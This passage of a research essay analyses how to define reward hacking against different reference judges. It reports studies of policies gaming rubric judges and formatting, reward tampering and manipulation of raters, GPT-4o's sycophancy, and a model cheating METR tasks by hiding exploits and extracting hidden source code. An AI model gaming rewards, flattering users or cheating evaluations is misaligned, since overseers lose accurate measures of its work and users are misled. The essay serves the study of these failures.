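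Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Under gpt-oss-120b, it showed no upward trend but stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The two judges made much the same kinds of errors. Often they gave credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements, or credited a claim that the answer only implied. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors.

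Everything so far concerns judges that misapply a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues then asked whether a policy could do well by a correctly applied rubric and still get worse. They took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and had the panel compare its answers with those of the untrained model. When the three judges had the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the ratings without the rubric changed as follows:

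| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that rubric writers can easily list what an answer should contain but can't list every way it could go wrong. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, and those that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The trained policy wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational.

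A better judge therefore doesn't make the reference final if the rubric it applies is incomplete. In this study, "the verdict of the strongest available judges" isn't a single verdict, because it reverses when they judge without the rubric. Their verdict without it looks closer to a fully informed judge's, mainly because they caught the fall in factual correctness. The loss of conciseness is less clearly a fault. A developer who wanted complete answers might accept some of it, for the same reason that reflection could lead to either length in the worked example.

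The panel's three models agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, but the researchers don't rule out mistakes that all three share with the judges they were checking. The choice of strong judge can also matter a good deal. On the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items, *Checking the Checkers* reports balanced accuracies from 55.65% to 84.81% across 18 judges, where guessing would give 50%.

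### Errors that researchers plant themselves

There is one way to know for certain that a judge is wrong, which is to build the error in. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do this with an environment called CHERRL. One judge scores each answer against its rubric. A second looks only for a planted feature, such as self-praise, and returns 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The policy trains on the combined score:

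$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b_{\text{target}}$$

The main experiments use $\alpha = 0.5$, so an answer with a clean score of 0.3 that includes the planted feature receives 0.8. The researchers can see both parts of the score, but the policy trains only on the total.

They define a policy as hacking when the average contribution of the bias is rising while the average true quality is flat or falling. A policy that adds self-praise while its answers are still improving is not yet hacking by this definition, although the pass-mark test in the worked example could already count some of its individual answers as hacks.

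Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two sets of tasks, one for following instructions and one for health questions. For each set, they planted four biases in separate runs: preferences for particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. They defined its start as the first step at which both the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature passed a threshold. It started between step 68 and step 478.

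On the instruction-following tasks, the policy exploited the favoured words from step 116, the favoured format from step 301 and self-praise from step 478. This order matches how often each feature accompanied good answers early in training. The odds of finding a favoured word were 1.09 times as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones. The ratio was 0.86 for the format and 0.53 for self-praise. A plausible explanation is that training reinforces a harmless-looking feature along with the good answers that contain it, so the policy reaches the planted bonus sooner. If so, the errors a policy finds first may be the hardest to tell apart from quality.

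Planting a bonus is the closest an experiment comes to having a fully informed judge, because the researchers know that self-praise earned those points for no good reason. But they know this only about the error they planted. The "unbiased" judge is an ordinary language model without the bonus, and Wang and colleagues call its score only an operational reference for quality. If that judge gives higher scores to long answers, CHERRL counts the extra points as real quality.

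The researchers also tested the trained models on outside benchmarks, and the results count against treating any one strong judge as final. Among the models trained on the instruction-following tasks, the one that had learned self-praise scored 23.7% on a strict test of following instructions, compared with 33.3% for a model trained without a planted bias. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising model scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. The researchers suspect that the habits their models had learned also raised their scores from the benchmark's judge. The difference on Arena-Hard is small, but a developer who had used its judge as the gold judge would have concluded that rewarding self-praise had made the model slightly better.

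## Measuring against a judge the model never exploited

A gold judge can be wrong because it shares a weakness with the judge that trained the policy. A judge can also be wrong because the policy changed the people or data behind it. The counterfactual unexploited judge is the one the company would have if the policy's exploits had not shaped the judge's revisions. It is meant to remove the policy's influence on those people and data.

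### How outputs reach the next judge

J3 rewards the assured tone because the raters who labelled its data had come to like that tone in the model's answers. The usual check on a new judge, comparing its scores with fresh labels from the same raters, wouldn't catch this. The scores and labels would agree because J3 accurately predicts the raters' changed preferences.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean changes that a learning algorithm causes in the data through its own predictions or behaviour. Its example is a content recommender that scores well by predicting what users will click. It can do this by learning what users like or by changing the users. The incentive to change them is "hidden" if the system doesn't act on it, though a different training method might lead it to do so.

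### Tampering and the current reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give this kind of influence a formal definition. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$. The implemented reward function, with parameters $\Theta_t$, produces the reward the agent observes, and the intended reward function has parameters $\Theta_*$:

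$$R_t = R(S_t;\Theta_t), \qquad R_t^* = R(S_t;\Theta_*).$$

The designers expect the implemented reward function to match the intended one, at least eventually, if certain conditions hold. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by making one of those conditions fail.

The question-answering company might have assumed that its raters' standards don't depend on how many of the model's answers they have read. The assured tone violated that condition, so it counts as tampering even though the model didn't plan to sway anyone. Padding doesn't count, because it exploited a flaw in J1 without changing it. Everitt and colleagues call that gaming and leave it outside their analysis. They also stress that nobody can identify tampering from the agent's environment alone, since the definition depends on which conditions the designers had in mind.

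In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a small grid. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives 1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two special tiles that flip the rewards. The designers require that the agent not walk around the user or step on those tiles.

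A standard reinforcement learning agent maximizes the rewards it will observe, so it sets the rewards for diamonds and rocks both to 1 and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it observes a reward of 3 per step, while the intended reward is −1.

One remedy is current-reward optimization. At time $k$, the agent evaluates all future states with its current reward function, so it maximizes $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_k)$ instead of $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_t)$. It therefore no longer gains reward directly from rewriting the function. How it responds to corrections depends on how it predicts its own later actions.

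Suppose the agent foresees that after a correction it will follow the new function. Under the current function, two rocks in the goal area are worth 2 per step, and a corrected agent would push them out again. The agent therefore walks around the user to keep its current function, and it goes on gathering rocks. If the agent instead ignores future revisions, it plans as if it will always pursue rocks. A correction doesn't change the value of that plan, so the agent has no reason to avoid the user. It passes the user on its way, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

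The result for the agent that ignores revision relies on two assumptions: the reward function does not affect the world directly, and the reward depends only on the state of the world, not on later versions of the function. Either could fail in practice. For example, an agent might want to change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues also see a use for agents that protect their reward functions, if accidental changes are a bigger danger than uncorrected mistakes.

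Current-reward optimization can keep a policy from trying to influence its next judge, but it doesn't provide a reference point for defining reward hacking. An agent that optimizes J3 and ignores the later switch to J4 has no reason to sway the raters for J4, but it still adopts the assured tone because J3 already rewards that tone.

### Learning that the agent can't influence

Another approach is to define the reward so that the agent's actions can't alter it. Armstrong and colleagues' example of a child seeking career advice, with a reward of 10 for banking and 1 for medicine, shows what this requires.

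To make this exact, let $e_\rho(h_n)$ be the average of the possible reward functions after the complete record $h_n$, weighted by the probabilities that the learning process $\rho$ gives them. The process is unriggable if, from any partial record $h_m$, the sum

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. The agent can then change which reward function it ends up with in a particular case, but not the average. With $R_B$ for the banker's reward function and $R_D$ for the doctor's, the three sets of beliefs about the parents give these averages:

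| Belief about the parents | Average after asking the mother | Average after asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, with either answer equally likely | $\frac12 R_B+\frac12 R_D$ | $\frac12 R_B+\frac12 R_D$ | uninfluenceable |
| Each answer is an independent coin toss | $\frac12 R_B+\frac12 R_D$ | $\frac12 R_B+\frac12 R_D$ | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | $R_B$ | $R_D$ | riggable |

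The first two rows have the same averages, but in the coin-toss case no fixed rule can determine which career is right when the parents would disagree. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking her makes the child certain of banking and asking him makes the child certain of medicine.

A learning process can be unriggable and still be open to manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that will play chess as white or black, depending on a coin toss, and is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, but the agent will choose the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

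In the riggable case, an agent will give up reward to steer the result. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under either reward function, the child still asks her, because $10-1=9$ is more than the 1 available from following the father's advice.

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy uses a counterfactual, which they explain with an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward that someone will write in the envelope in an hour can write its own. An agent told to maximize the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched it on gains nothing by doing so. In general, the designer picks a default policy $\pi$ and defines the probability of each reward function in environment $\mu$ as

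$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\,P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

The agent's actual policy doesn't appear in the formula, so the agent can gather evidence about what would have happened but can't change it.

They tested this on a grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so the correct career was whatever she would say. An agent that hadn't asked either parent gave each career a probability of one half. The table compares an agent using the original learning process with one using the counterfactual version.

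| What the parents would say | Original agent's apparent value | Its true value | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the original agent knows this but doesn't ask. Until it asks, the question is officially undecided, and taking the money has an apparent value of $\frac12\times10-0.1=4.9$. If it asked, the money would be worth nothing to it. The true value of taking the money is −0.1, because under the correct reward function the agent has only wasted a step.

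In the coin-toss case, the original agent asks the father because he is closer. This earns an average of 5.2 when the mother would have agreed with him and −0.3 when she would have disagreed, so the true average is 2.45. A counterfactual reference should reveal the same kind of gap between apparent and true value in the assured tone, which J3 scores 9 and the counterfactual judge scores 4.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A company that revises its judges in response to what it sees is running such a process. It can use the counterfactual judge as a comparison, but it shouldn't expect its actual revisions to be uninfluenceable.

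### Two meanings of "unexploited"

The envelope removes all of the agent's influence, including anything useful that people learned by watching it. This matters for padding if there was no audit and the developers noticed J1's flaw only because the model kept exploiting it.

"The judge the model never exploited" could then mean two things. One is the unexposed judge, which the company would have if the exploit had never occurred. This judge still gives padding an 8, because nobody would have corrected the flaw. The other is the unswayed judge, which gives padding a 2. The company would have this judge if its staff had learned from the exploit without coming to like it.

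| Behaviour | Unexposed judge | Unswayed judge |
|---|---|---|
| Padding, if an audit of human-written answers found the flaw | hack | hack |
| Padding, if the model's own answers revealed the flaw | not a hack | hack |
| Assured tone without caveats | hack | hack |
| Invented sources | not a hack | not a hack |

Everitt and colleagues identify the same difficulty with counterfactual rewards. An agent that uses them may ignore a real correction if the default policy would never have prompted it.

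This is a serious fault in a reference for reward hacking, because the unexposed judge would approve behaviours that developers have already caught and corrected. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls the usual response to reward hacking "patching", in which someone notices bad behaviour and changes the reward. If researchers fixed an essay rubric only after their model began submitting titles with no essay, for instance, the unexposed judge would still approve those submissions.

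Building the unexposed judge also requires a list of the exploits to remove from history, but the reference was supposed to identify those exploits. A developer can avoid this problem by removing all the policy's outputs, as Armstrong and colleagues' construction does. But this also removes outputs that showed the company something it wanted. If the company had decided that it wanted reports of conflicting sources only after seeing the model write some, the unexposed judge would reject those reports.

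The unswayed judge has neither fault, but it requires someone to decide which influences count as information. One way is to compare raters who have read few of the model's answers with raters who have read many, and to show half of each group the evidence behind the answers. Suppose they score the assured tone as follows (the figures are invented):

| Raters | Without the evidence | With the evidence |
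|---|---|---|
| Had read few of the model's answers | 4 | 3 |
| Had read many | 9 | 4 |

Reading many answers raises the score by 5 points, but by only 1 point among raters who can see which caveats are missing. Most of the effect depends on raters not knowing what the answer left out, so "sway" is a fair name for it.

If the last figure were 8 instead of 4, the experienced raters would like the tone despite knowing its drawbacks. They might have noticed that readers understand plain statements better, which the company could check with customers, or they might just have got used to the tone. If the change is purely one of taste, no further measurement will show whether to undo it, and the company has to decide. Everitt and colleagues' definition requires the same choice when designers list the conditions under which they trust the reward function. A company can at least write that list before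 it knows which behaviours will count as reward hacking under it.

The raters who have read few answers are a small, practical version of the unexposed judge, and the company needs them to measure the effect of exposure. Armstrong and colleagues had a good reason to remove all influence, since they were designing an agent that couldn't gain by steering its own reward. But for deciding which past behaviours were hacks, only the unswayed judge gives sensible verdicts on errors that the exploits revealed.

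### The choice of baseline

Any claim about what would have happened requires an alternative history. In the grid experiment, the correct career was the mother's choice only because the default policy was to walk to her. If the default had been to walk to the father, the original agent's 5.2 in the coin-toss case would have been its true value, and the researchers would have found no gap.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily specify a reward for it and an agent could easily do harm by manipulating it. People's preferences are one example. The paper's method scores an action as if the delicate part had developed along a baseline that the agent doesn't control.

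They illustrate it with an agent fetching an ice cream. A short path gives a reward of 10 and a long path a reward of 1, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. Under the path-specific objective, the agent scores the short path as if the person were still there even after a push, so it takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent uses the short path. In the company's case, the corresponding rule would ignore changes in the raters caused by the model's answers but respect a change of aim that came from somewhere else.

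The paper compares three baselines, which would treat the company's raters differently:

- A policy baseline asks how the raters would have developed if a trusted model had been writing the answers. This is the most principled option, but it requires a good simulation of the raters.
- A state baseline applies a rule for how raters' standards change naturally, such as the monthly drift that Chen and colleagues estimated from votes on other models.
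- A fixed-state baseline keeps the raters as they were. It is the easiest to apply, but if the company froze the whole judge at J2, reports of conflicting sources would score 2 and count as a hack, although the company wanted them for its own reasons.

Even a good policy baseline removes only the chosen model's influence. The raters may also use other companies' chatbots that sound just as confident, so they might have come to give the assured tone a 6 even without this model's answers, and the tone would then pass.

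Farquhar and his co-authors tested all three baselines in a simulation of content recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulated users become more interested in whatever the system shows them. All three baselines removed the system's incentive to change users' preferences and slowed the drift in those preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The policy baseline, which used random recommendations, did slightly better than the other two. But preferences kept drifting under all three, and even purely random recommendations caused some drift.

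The same could happen to the company's raters. They may come to like a model's accidental habit just by seeing it often, even if the model gains nothing by swaying them. So removing the incentive to tamper doesn't guarantee that the model won't sway its judge.

### Errors that no baseline removes

Changing the baseline doesn't help with the invented sources, because nobody would have checked the citations even without the model's influence. If the company built ten counterfactual judges from ten different baselines, all ten could accept the sources. Their agreement wouldn't be evidence of accuracy, because they would all have the same gap in knowledge. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that designers who use methods against tampering must still specify a good reward function.

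The two meanings of "unexploited" give different results again once somebody discovers the error. Suppose a customer finds that a source in one of the model's answers doesn't exist, and complains. The unswayed judge rejects invented sources from then on, but the unexposed judge doesn't, because without the model's answer there would have been no complaint. So the unswayed judge can reflect everything the company knows but, unlike the idealized judge, nothing more.

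### Approximations a developer could use

The simplest approximation is to retrain the judge without the policy's outputs, using answers written by people or by an older model. In the worked example, J3's raters would have had less chance to get used to the assured tone. But they might still see the model's answers elsewhere, and the new judge would not be trained on the answers it has to score. The improvement Wolf and colleagues found over repeated rounds came from labelling the current policy's own answers, using a gold judge that nothing could influence. A company with human raters has to weigh that benefit against the risk that the policy's answers will influence the raters.

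Developers can also rotate raters, so that a model seldom benefits from the people it has changed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested a similar idea from the work on hidden incentives by moving recommendation systems between groups of simulated users at every step. Users' preferences drifted less at first because the moves slowed the systems' learning. They later drifted more because the moves also made the systems more accurate, and in this simulation accurate recommendations strengthen the preferences they match.

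A more precise method is to collect approval separately from the actions taken. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) have the policy choose two actions independently at each step. The agent carries out one, $a$, and a supervisor scores the other, $k$, for its long-term merits. Training uses only that score. If carrying out $a$ corrupts the feedback, the corruption affects the score for $k$, which was chosen independently, so it doesn't favour $a$.

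The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount $c_{s'}$ to every possible score once the agent has reached state $s'$. With $\delta(s,k)$ for the supervisor's true approval of $k$ in state $s$, the expected training update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big].$$

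The corruption factors out because $a$ and $k$ are independent. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1, so the average update is the same as it would be with uncorrupted feedback.

The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the feedback the agent receives, so the agent can change its feedback by moving the blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the observed and true feedback ever differed by more than 10.

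| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return from the task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Training on rewards the agent couldn't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval rows use a policy-gradient algorithm. With Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. Most of the improvement over standard training came before decoupling was added, from having the agent maximize approval of its immediate action instead of planning for future rewards. Penalizing tampering failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

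These results depend on an accurate supervisor, since the approval scores came from a network trained with access to the true rewards. Each result averages only two training runs. *REALab* (2020), which introduced the simulated world, acknowledges that this world allows fewer kinds of tampering than the real one and that its feedback blocks are less involved in the task than human feedback would be.

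The assured tone shows where the method's main assumption can fail. Suppose a careful answer deserves a 6 and an assured one a 4, and reading an assured answer makes a rater add 3 points to the next score. If raters score the answer they have just read, the assured answer gets a 7 and beats the careful one, which gets a 6. Under decoupled approval, if half the answers raters read beforehand are assured, every scored answer gains an average of 1.5 points. The careful answer then leads by 7.5 to 5.5, which is the correct difference of 2 points.

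But raters who have come to like an assured tone will probably raise their scores only for assured answers. If a share $p$ of the answers they read beforehand is assured, an assured answer scores $4+3p$ on average, while a careful one still scores 6. Decoupled approval therefore favours the assured tone when $p$ is above two thirds. Uesato and colleagues call actions with this effect "self-aggrandizing" and admit that such actions violate the assumption. They suspect that the method may still work while these actions are rare, which fits this example, but they leave a careful investigation to later work.

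Text adds another complication, because a rater has to read an answer to score it. In the apple world, the supervisor can score an action without experiencing its effects, but a persuasive answer can influence its own score as the rater reads it, no matter how carefully the developer keeps that answer separate from the ones users see.

*MONA* has a similar limitation. It rewards each step with an overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be, made without looking at the actual consequences. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning led it to write trivially easy tests, while *MONA* avoided this and produced code that did better on separate, high-quality tests. But *MONA* also prevents the model from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. And it still leaves an incentive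 to make the overseer overestimate an action, so Farquhar, Varma and their co-authors say that it can't cure flattery, where a single response both misleads the rater and earns the reward. The assured tone also does both in a single response.

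## Behaviour that was rewarded first and penalized later

After revising a judge, a developer can regrade the old outputs and count how many verdicts change. In an invented example, a company has saved 1,000 outputs from a model trained under J1 and runs J2 on all of them.

| | J2 passes | J2 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 passed | 500 | 200 | 700 |
| J1 failed | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Total | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

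If J2 is the reference, the hacks are the 200 outputs that J1 passed and J2 fails. The hacking rate is their share of everything J1 passed:

$$\frac{200}{700} \approx 28.6\%.$$

Suppose the company reads these 200 outputs and finds that J2 rejects 80 of them only because the aim has changed, for instance because they are long. By the original aim those 80 were good, so the rate against that aim is

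$$\frac{200-80}{700} = \frac{120}{700} \approx 17.1\%.$$

The lower figure assumes that the 500 outputs both judges pass meet the original aim. If 35 of them cite sources that don't exist, and neither judge checks citations, the rate rises to 155/700, or 22.1%.

A hacking rate doesn't count the 50 outputs that J1 failed and J2 passes, because an output has to pass the judge in force to be a hack. If J2 is right about them, J1 wrongly penalized good outputs, and training on J1 made the policy less likely to produce similar ones. The overall pass rate doesn't show these outputs either, since it falls by only 15 points, from 70% to 55%, while 250 verdicts change.

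### Wrong answers and flattery

Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, found a clear error in a judge while training small language models on different mixtures of rewards. In one of 16 runs, a 4-billion-parameter model trained only on questions with known answers, and GPT-4o decided whether each response matched the known answer. Su then tested the model on 150 factual questions from a set not used in training. GPT-4o marked 47 of its responses (31.3%) correct, compared with 5.3% for the untrained model, but 40 of those 47 (85%) did not contain the known answer. Of all the trained model's responses, only 6.7% contained the known answer, slightly fewer than the untrained model's 8.0%.

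The model had learned to write headers, bullet points and bold text, and often a made-up section called "Key context". GPT-4o gave at least 95% of the responses the same grade in all five repeat gradings, so chance doesn't explain the passes. When Su had GPT-4o add this kind of structure to the untrained model's responses without changing their content, their pass rate rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, which is good evidence that formatting influenced the judge's grades. Su's suggestion that the trained model had already gained all it could from formatting is less certain, because reformatting by GPT-4o raised the trained model's score on these questions by another 10 points, although reformatting by a different model lowered it by 1.3.

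Su replaced the judge's long prompt, which was full of worked examples, with five lines asking only whether the response means the same as the known answer. The behaviour has not reappeared since, over many later runs. However, it had appeared in only one of 16 runs under the old prompt. At that rate, another 16 runs with the old prompt would have shown no sign of it about 36% of the time, so the strength of this evidence depends on the number of later runs.

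The wrong responses were hacks by original intent, because the reward was for correct answers, and a fully informed judge would also reject them. The new judge probably would too, though Su doesn't report running it on the old responses. The two versions of the counterfactual judge would reach different verdicts. The model's own sudden jump in score exposed the flaw, so the unexposed judge would still have the old prompt and pass the responses, while the unswayed judge would reject them. The number of hacks is also uncertain, because word matching can miss a correct response that is phrased differently, or accept one that mentions the known answer and then concludes something else.

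On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes this to too much weight on short-term feedback. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this signal weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

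The new version did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it before launch liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users had liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

The evidence of original intent is unusually good here because the Model Spec, OpenAI's written statement of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The flattery was therefore a hack from the start by that standard. If the reference point is the latest judge, whether the flattery was a hack depends on the date. On 25 April the latest judge was the reward that had just trained the model, so nothing the model had learned from it could count as a hack. OpenAI has since decided to include tests for sycophancy in its launch process, and flattery that fails those tests is a hack by the newer standard.

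An idealized judge would surely reject answers that fuel someone's anger, but might accept some of the milder expressions of warmth. OpenAI said that no single default personality could suit all of its 500 million weekly users, and it planned to let them choose from several.

The counterfactual judge is the hardest to estimate because it depends on why users gave a thumbs-up to agreeable answers. If people like agreement whatever they have read before, the ratings were biased from the start, and a judge built without the model's influence would share that bias. If earlier versions of ChatGPT taught users to expect agreement, the model's own outputs helped shape the ratings. Ratings from people new to ChatGPT could help separate these explanations, but neither of OpenAI's two accounts includes any. The accounts also don't show how much of the sycophancy came from the new signal, since OpenAI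 presents the combination of causes only as an early assessment.

### A habit that became tiresome

The goblin metaphors are harder to classify because hardly any were clearly wrong on their own. The model's instructions for the Nerdy personality were to be playful and to undercut pretension through language. A goblin metaphor does roughly that, and OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, but people objected when the model kept using them.

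A judge that scores one answer at a time can't detect a habit that spans many answers. If it gives 8 out of 10 to an answer with a goblin in it, it will give 8 to the ten-thousandth such answer. Each answer might also pass by original intent when read alone, although none of the designers would have wanted a model that does this across ten thousand conversations. The test in the worked example compares two scores for one behaviour, so its result depends on whether "behaviour" means the sentence, which is probably fine by original intent, or the habit, which is a hack.

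The latest judge may not reject either of them. OpenAI removed a bonus for goblins but doesn't report adding a penalty, so a judge without the bonus may neither reward nor penalize goblins. The explicit prohibition came in the instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* quotes these instructions as banning goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". They were written for a finished model, and a judge used in training may not enforce them.

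OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, yet goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without that personality. The Nerdy judge never scored those samples, so they count as hacks in the strict sense only if whatever did score them gave them a pass, and OpenAI doesn't report those scores.

The assured tone in the worked example won raters over, whereas people grew tired of the goblins. The unexposed judge would therefore still have the Nerdy bonus, since nobody would have had a reason to remove it. The unswayed judge depends on whether growing tired of a word counts as information. It seems to be partly information, because a model's repetitiveness is a real fault that staff can notice only by reading many answers. But if a person now dislikes every mention of a goblin, however apt, their taste has also changed. An idealized judge could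 either accept or penalize the occasional goblin. OpenAI observes that some people find the habit delightful and others annoying, and it published a command that removes the prohibition from Codex.

### Corrections in both directions

In these cases the judge was too generous, but the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, were often too strict. A model receives a description of a problem and the existing code, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. The patch then passes or fails a hidden set of tests. Cheating on a benchmark is task gaming, but developers also use tests of this kind as judges in training.

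OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), which make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only a particular implementation. For one problem, they imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working patch that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description didn't ask for, such as fixes for three bugs when the description covered only one.

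Other researchers found the opposite error, in which tests passed wrong patches. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for about half the problems, partly by writing plausible but wrong patches to see which ones passed. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed before, and the leading system's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. *UTBoost* (2025) had earlier found 169 wrong patches that were graded as passing on the same benchmark. Correcting those grades, along with an error in how the benchmark read test results, changed 24.4% of the rankings.

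Yu and colleagues were estimating the 200 in the regrading calculation, and OpenAI was looking for the 50. A study that looks for only one kind of error can miss the other. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches that AI agents wrote. For its main analysis, METR sent maintainers only patches that had passed the tests and assumed they would reject all the others, which sets the 50 to zero. METR considered this assumption fairly reasonable, but the 82 flawed problems suggest that it was not entirely safe. Maintainers may also want more from a patch than a correct fix, so some of their rejections could reflect a different aim rather than an error in the tests.

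When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which it later audited. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the 731 public tasks. In one, AI agents investigated suspect tasks and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. In the other, software engineers found 249 (34.1%). Some tests were too strict and others so limited that an incomplete fix could pass, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit that found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, a narrower category than broken. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, Datacurve found that the benchmark's graders accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. These rates are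 less reliable because Datacurve promotes a competing benchmark and used a language model to decide which patches were correct.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would earn only 72.6%, so the leading model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Using the engineers' count, the minimum is 14.4%. Some of these passes probably came from overly lenient tests, but others may have come from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that should have been almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which software version had introduced it.

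A working patch that failed because of an unmentioned function name passes when judged by the original intent, at least if the benchmark was meant to test whether models can fix software. NIST, the US standards institute, likewise holds that an evaluation's scoring functions must capture the evaluator's intent. An idealized judge would also pass the patch. The latest judge is harder to identify, because OpenAI abandoned the tests instead of repairing them. The stronger tests from Yu and colleagues wouldn't necessarily help, because when a patch must pass every test, adding more can't turn a fail into a pass.

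The original tests were too strict because they were written to check one particular human fix, not because of any model's exploits. The counterfactual judge can therefore keep the corrections. But if the developer constructs that judge by removing every model output from history, the corrections disappear too, because the auditors used o3's failures to decide where to look.

### Three scores for the same attempts

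Agreement that a behaviour is a hack may still leave a large question open. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. On one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores such attempts:

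| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

All four references probably count these attempts as cheating. The attempts violated the tasks' constraints, they fail METR's current method, and it is hard to see what further information would excuse them. The counterfactual judge would presumably fail them too, because METR describes its method as standard and so did not invent it in response to Sol. Yet the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest.

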